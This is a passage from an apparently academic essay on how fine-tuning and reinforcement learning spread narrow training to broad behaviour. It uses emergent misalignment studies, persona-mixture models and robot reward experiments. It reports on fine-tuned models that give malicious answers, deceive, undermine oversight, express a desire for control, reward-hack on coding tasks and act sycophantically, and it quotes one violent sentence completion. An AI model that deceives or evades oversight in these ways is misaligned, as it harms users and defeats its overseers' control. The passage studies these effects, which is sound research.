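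DPO and GRPO lower the probability of some responses as well as raising others, which can also make rare responses rarer as a side effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", where lowering the probability of an already unlikely response mostly raises that of the most likely one, while the others lose probability. Take three responses with probabilities 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. One gradient step on their softmax scores, with a learning rate of 1, to push down the third changes the probabilities to 0.953, 0.047 and 0.0002. The second response loses more than half its probability, although the step targeted only the third.

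### A test on robots

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) compared the tilt's predictions with the results of reinforcement learning on robot controllers. In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned reward model scored its attempts from camera images, but scored opening the wrong drawer nearly as high as opening the right one. Training raised the success rate from 17% to 27% and the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. The tilt predicts both increases, because both outcomes scored well above the robot's average attempt.

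The accuracy of the predictions depended on what training could change. When training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen network, the tilt's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes across 26 comparisons on two tasks. When training adjusted all 252 million parameters, the tilt still correctly predicted the direction of every significant change, but Luo and colleagues call it "a first-order description" in this case because fine-tuning also creates new behavior.

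A second task shows how training in one situation can change behavior in another. The robot had to stack a bright red cube, with a decoy cube nearby. When the decoy was always nearly the same red, training raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69%. When training mixed scenes with near-red decoys and scenes with blue ones, the rate fell from 18% to zero, including in the near-red scenes. If near-red scenes had been tilted separately, the rate in them would have risen both times. But the controller chose cubes by position and made the same choice for both kinds of decoy, so training on the blue scenes also changed its behavior in the near-red ones.

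### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training was supervised, so the model learned to imitate flawed programs and received no reward.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment. One test used eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. After training on insecure code, 7.5% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The difference is about 3.7 nats in log-odds, though 0.2% is only one or two answers out of roughly 800. Other tests also included GPT-4o before fine-tuning. Higher scores are better in each row.

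| Test of GPT-4o | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Answering truthfully (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Alignment of sentence completions | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. Of their original model's answers to these questions, 20% were misaligned, compared with only 6% for 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rates vary with the judge and the scoring threshold, and that some tests don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

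The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after the same kind of training in all four large model families it tests. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on general questions. Medical advice is closer than code to the questions about safety and harm in their test, so the models had to generalize less.

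Other narrow datasets produce higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. On questions about other subjects, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The study also measured the probabilities of fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, that the medical model had written. In nine of ten validation pairs, fine-tuning made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one, even in the finance and sports models, which had written neither answer.

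However, supervised training does not test whether sampling limits what training can do, because it takes its examples from a dataset. A skeptic can accept all these results and still hold that training on a model's own responses, guided only by a reward, could not have produced them.

### Broad changes from reinforcement learning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They rewarded it for inaccurate answers in one of four areas: code, health, law or car maintenance. The model had to produce the bad answers itself, and the reward was only a score. It nevertheless became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions as training went on. Rewarding accurate answers did not have this effect.

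Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with "helpful-only" models, which had no safety training. Supervised training made GPT-4o about equally misaligned whether or not it had been safety-trained. Training with rewards made the helpful-only version of o3-mini substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own responses, as one would expect if training can reinforce only what the model already produces.

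Training rewarded bad answers to the training questions, but the change appeared in answers to other questions, which training never sampled or rewarded. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a behavior more likely without ever sampling it, provided that it samples something related.

Not every bad reward spreads this way. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems, a form of reward hacking. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but deceived, made things up and undermined oversight more often. Other researchers did find broad misalignment after reward hacking, according to Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*

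### From trained to untrained subjects

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely behavior on an untrained subject follows behavior on the trained one. They used supervised data to teach five chat models either unsafe advice or sycophancy on one subject, then tested them on others. Across many training settings, the two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the untrained subject) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

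where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, much as log-odds do on a slightly different curve. For illustration, take a = −1 and b = 0.6. Raising unsafe advice from 1% to 90% on the trained subject then raises it from 0.8% to 41% on the untrained one.

For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted all five models well (R² of at least 0.9). When a model was left out of the fit, predictions for it were less accurate for unsafe advice (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94). Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so gentler training reduced the spread to other subjects mainly because the model learned less.

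Schreiber and Goldstein report a finding that seems to conflict with this but is consistent with a line that has a low enough intercept. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early kept most of the skill and avoided the side effect. With a = −3 and b = 1, a rate of 50% on the trained subject means only 0.1% elsewhere, and 99% means 25%, so a developer would see almost no transfer until the trained behavior was nearly complete.

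When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice, the slope of the line for do-it-yourself advice depended on which layers they trained. It was 0.63 when they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the rates on trained and untrained subjects were nearly equal.

A model can also learn the narrow behavior alone. Soligo et al. (2026) achieved this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* by adding a KL divergence penalty to fine-tuning. Without the penalty, training favored general misalignment, which fitted the data better and was more robust to small disturbances. The ordinary penalty covers only the training prompts, so a developer who wants to prevent broad changes should also apply it to prompts outside the training subject.

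### A mixture of personas

A defender of the original argument can reply that these experiments only move the limit from behaviors to hidden characters. Suppose a language model is a mixture of personas, each with its own consistent way of responding:

P(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(y | x)

The weight wₖ is the probability that the model responds as persona k. In the simplest version, the weights are the same for every prompt.

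Suppose a model has an ordinary persona with 99% weight and a rare one with 1%. If training rewards something that only the rare persona does on the training prompts, a tilt of 6.9 nats in its favor raises its weight from 1% to 91%. On an unrelated prompt where the rare persona expresses some value half the time and the ordinary persona never does, the model's rate of expressing that value rises from 0.5% to about 46%, although training never sampled that behavior.

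The same tilt does little for a persona that starts with a weight of 10⁻¹². Its weight rises about a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, and the value appears once in two billion responses. The reward gap, β and the number of samples still set limits, but now on the persona's weight. The tilt changes the persona's odds as it would any behavior's, according to the rewards that each persona earns on the training prompts, regardless of the probability of the value expression. The third premise of the argument therefore concerns the wrong quantity, because a persona that often writes the rewarded code may hold a value that never comes up in coding.

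Supervised data can reach rarer personas, at least if training works like Bayesian updating. Suppose a malicious persona is 50 times as likely as an ordinary one to write each of several flawed programs. Eight independent examples would then raise its weight from 10⁻¹² to about 98%. Gradient training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows why a dataset can make a persona likely even if the model would practically never have sampled it. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with Owain Evans, a coauthor of the original study of emergent misalignment, models can also combine harmless-looking clues with knowledge from pretraining and infer a much broader character.

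Wang and colleagues found evidence for such personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. References to a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained with rewards for bad answers.

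Two other studies connect the spread of a behavior to what the model contained beforehand. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answer will be afterward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a shared default persona influences behavior in every context, alongside more local personas. Under this proposal, changes to the default persona spread widely, while changes to a local persona tend to stay within its context.

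The simplest mixture does not fit all the data. If training changed only the weights of two fixed personas, and did so equally on all prompts, then plotting the rate on an untrained subject against the rate on the trained one, both in percentages, would give a straight line. The sycophancy results fit this pattern, but the unsafe-advice results do not. In the illustration with a = −1 and b = 0.6, trained rates of 1%, 50% and 99% correspond to untrained rates of 0.8%, 16% and 65%. A straight line between the first and last points would give 33% at the middle one, not 16%. For the unsafe-advice results, either the weights depend on the prompt or training also changes the personas.

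Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Different training data produced different patterns of misconduct, and none matched the effect of any single feature. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Training seems, at least, to mix several personas in new proportions.

### Values as dispositions

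The argument's second premise, that a value is a set of outputs, makes values easier to measure but leaves out part of what people usually mean by the word. An honest person is disposed to tell the truth even in situations they have not yet faced. Schreiber and Goldstein treat a model's sentence completions as evidence of such a disposition. One of their prompts begins, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun and then killing them.

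A rate of zero on one set of prompts is weak evidence that a model lacks a disposition, because ordinary tests can miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers to general questions when the prompt resembled a coding task. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

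One could keep the second premise by defining a value as a set of outputs over all possible prompts. This definition includes anything a disposition would lead the model to do. But then the third premise covers too little, because it concerns only the training prompts.

It is less clear whether training selects dispositions already created in pretraining or builds new ones. On the persona view, training on bad data strengthens an existing character, which makes that character's other behaviors more likely too. Wang and colleagues favor this explanation, and it accounts for how little data is needed to reverse the change. Fine-tuning their misaligned model on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5% within 35 small training steps, even though the model had become misaligned by training on code.

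Alternatively, training may assemble dispositions from smaller parts. Clay and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where partial rewards led a model to combine separate reasoning steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had used in fine-tuning. According to Qureshi, Evans leans toward the view that most sophisticated agency in models comes from personas, but sees reward hacking as a possible exception, since it may reflect a drive for reward that isn't fully part of the assistant's character.

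Emergent misalignment can't settle whether training only selects personas or can also build dispositions. Villains are common in fiction and online, so both views predict that training can easily produce a malicious character. The views disagree about characters that pretraining text hardly contains, such as an adviser who reasons from within a little-documented moral tradition. Rewards for related behavior might produce such an adviser if training can build dispositions and the model can already produce the parts of the behavior, but would not if training only selects personas. A test would need a value that is rare in the pretraining text, not merely in the model's default answers.

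### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu draw a similar distinction for abilities. They define a model's accessible support, a broader version of effective support, as the behaviors it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes an accessible behavior more reliable, and creates one if it adds a new behavior to the accessible support. In their view, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, depending on where the candidate responses come from and whether the process can reach responses that the base model practically could not.

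They sort behaviors into four groups:

| Situation before training | What training must do |
|---|---|
| The model already shows the behavior reliably, and the training data cover it | Stabilize it |
| The behavior is rare but appears in a large sample | Select and reinforce it |
| The behavior lies behind several unlikely steps | Change how the model generates attempts, for example with search or rewards for steps |
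| The behavior has no support in the model | Supply new information, tools or a different learning process |

Li and Liu anticipate the objection that reinforcement learning has produced strategies no human demonstrated. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they attribute this to rewards combined with search, tools or feedback from an environment, not to rewards alone. On this view, the partial rewards of Clay and colleagues are consistent with the theory, because rewarding steps changes which attempts the model makes. Li and Liu also concede that supervised and reinforcement learning take very different paths through a network's parameters, but they reply that no optimizer can amplify an unsupported behavior that is never generated or evaluated.

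Emergent misalignment shows that this reply does not extend to behaviors that are merely rare. The training data contained no malicious answers to general questions, and nobody evaluated such answers during training, yet they became more common. Li and Liu ask whether demonstrations or sampled responses include the target behavior, but training can raise its probability through shared parameters even when neither does. A complete account would also have to cover which other behaviors share the target behavior's causes inside the network.

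Whether a behavior counts as elicited or created also depends on how many responses researchers sample. If training makes a one-in-2,000 behavior common, a researcher who drew 100 samples beforehand would probably report a new capability, while one who drew 10,000 would report an existing one. Li and Liu accept this dependence and offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept, not a quantity with a single correct estimate. Researchers who claim that training created a value therefore need to state how many responses they sampled beforehand and on which prompts.
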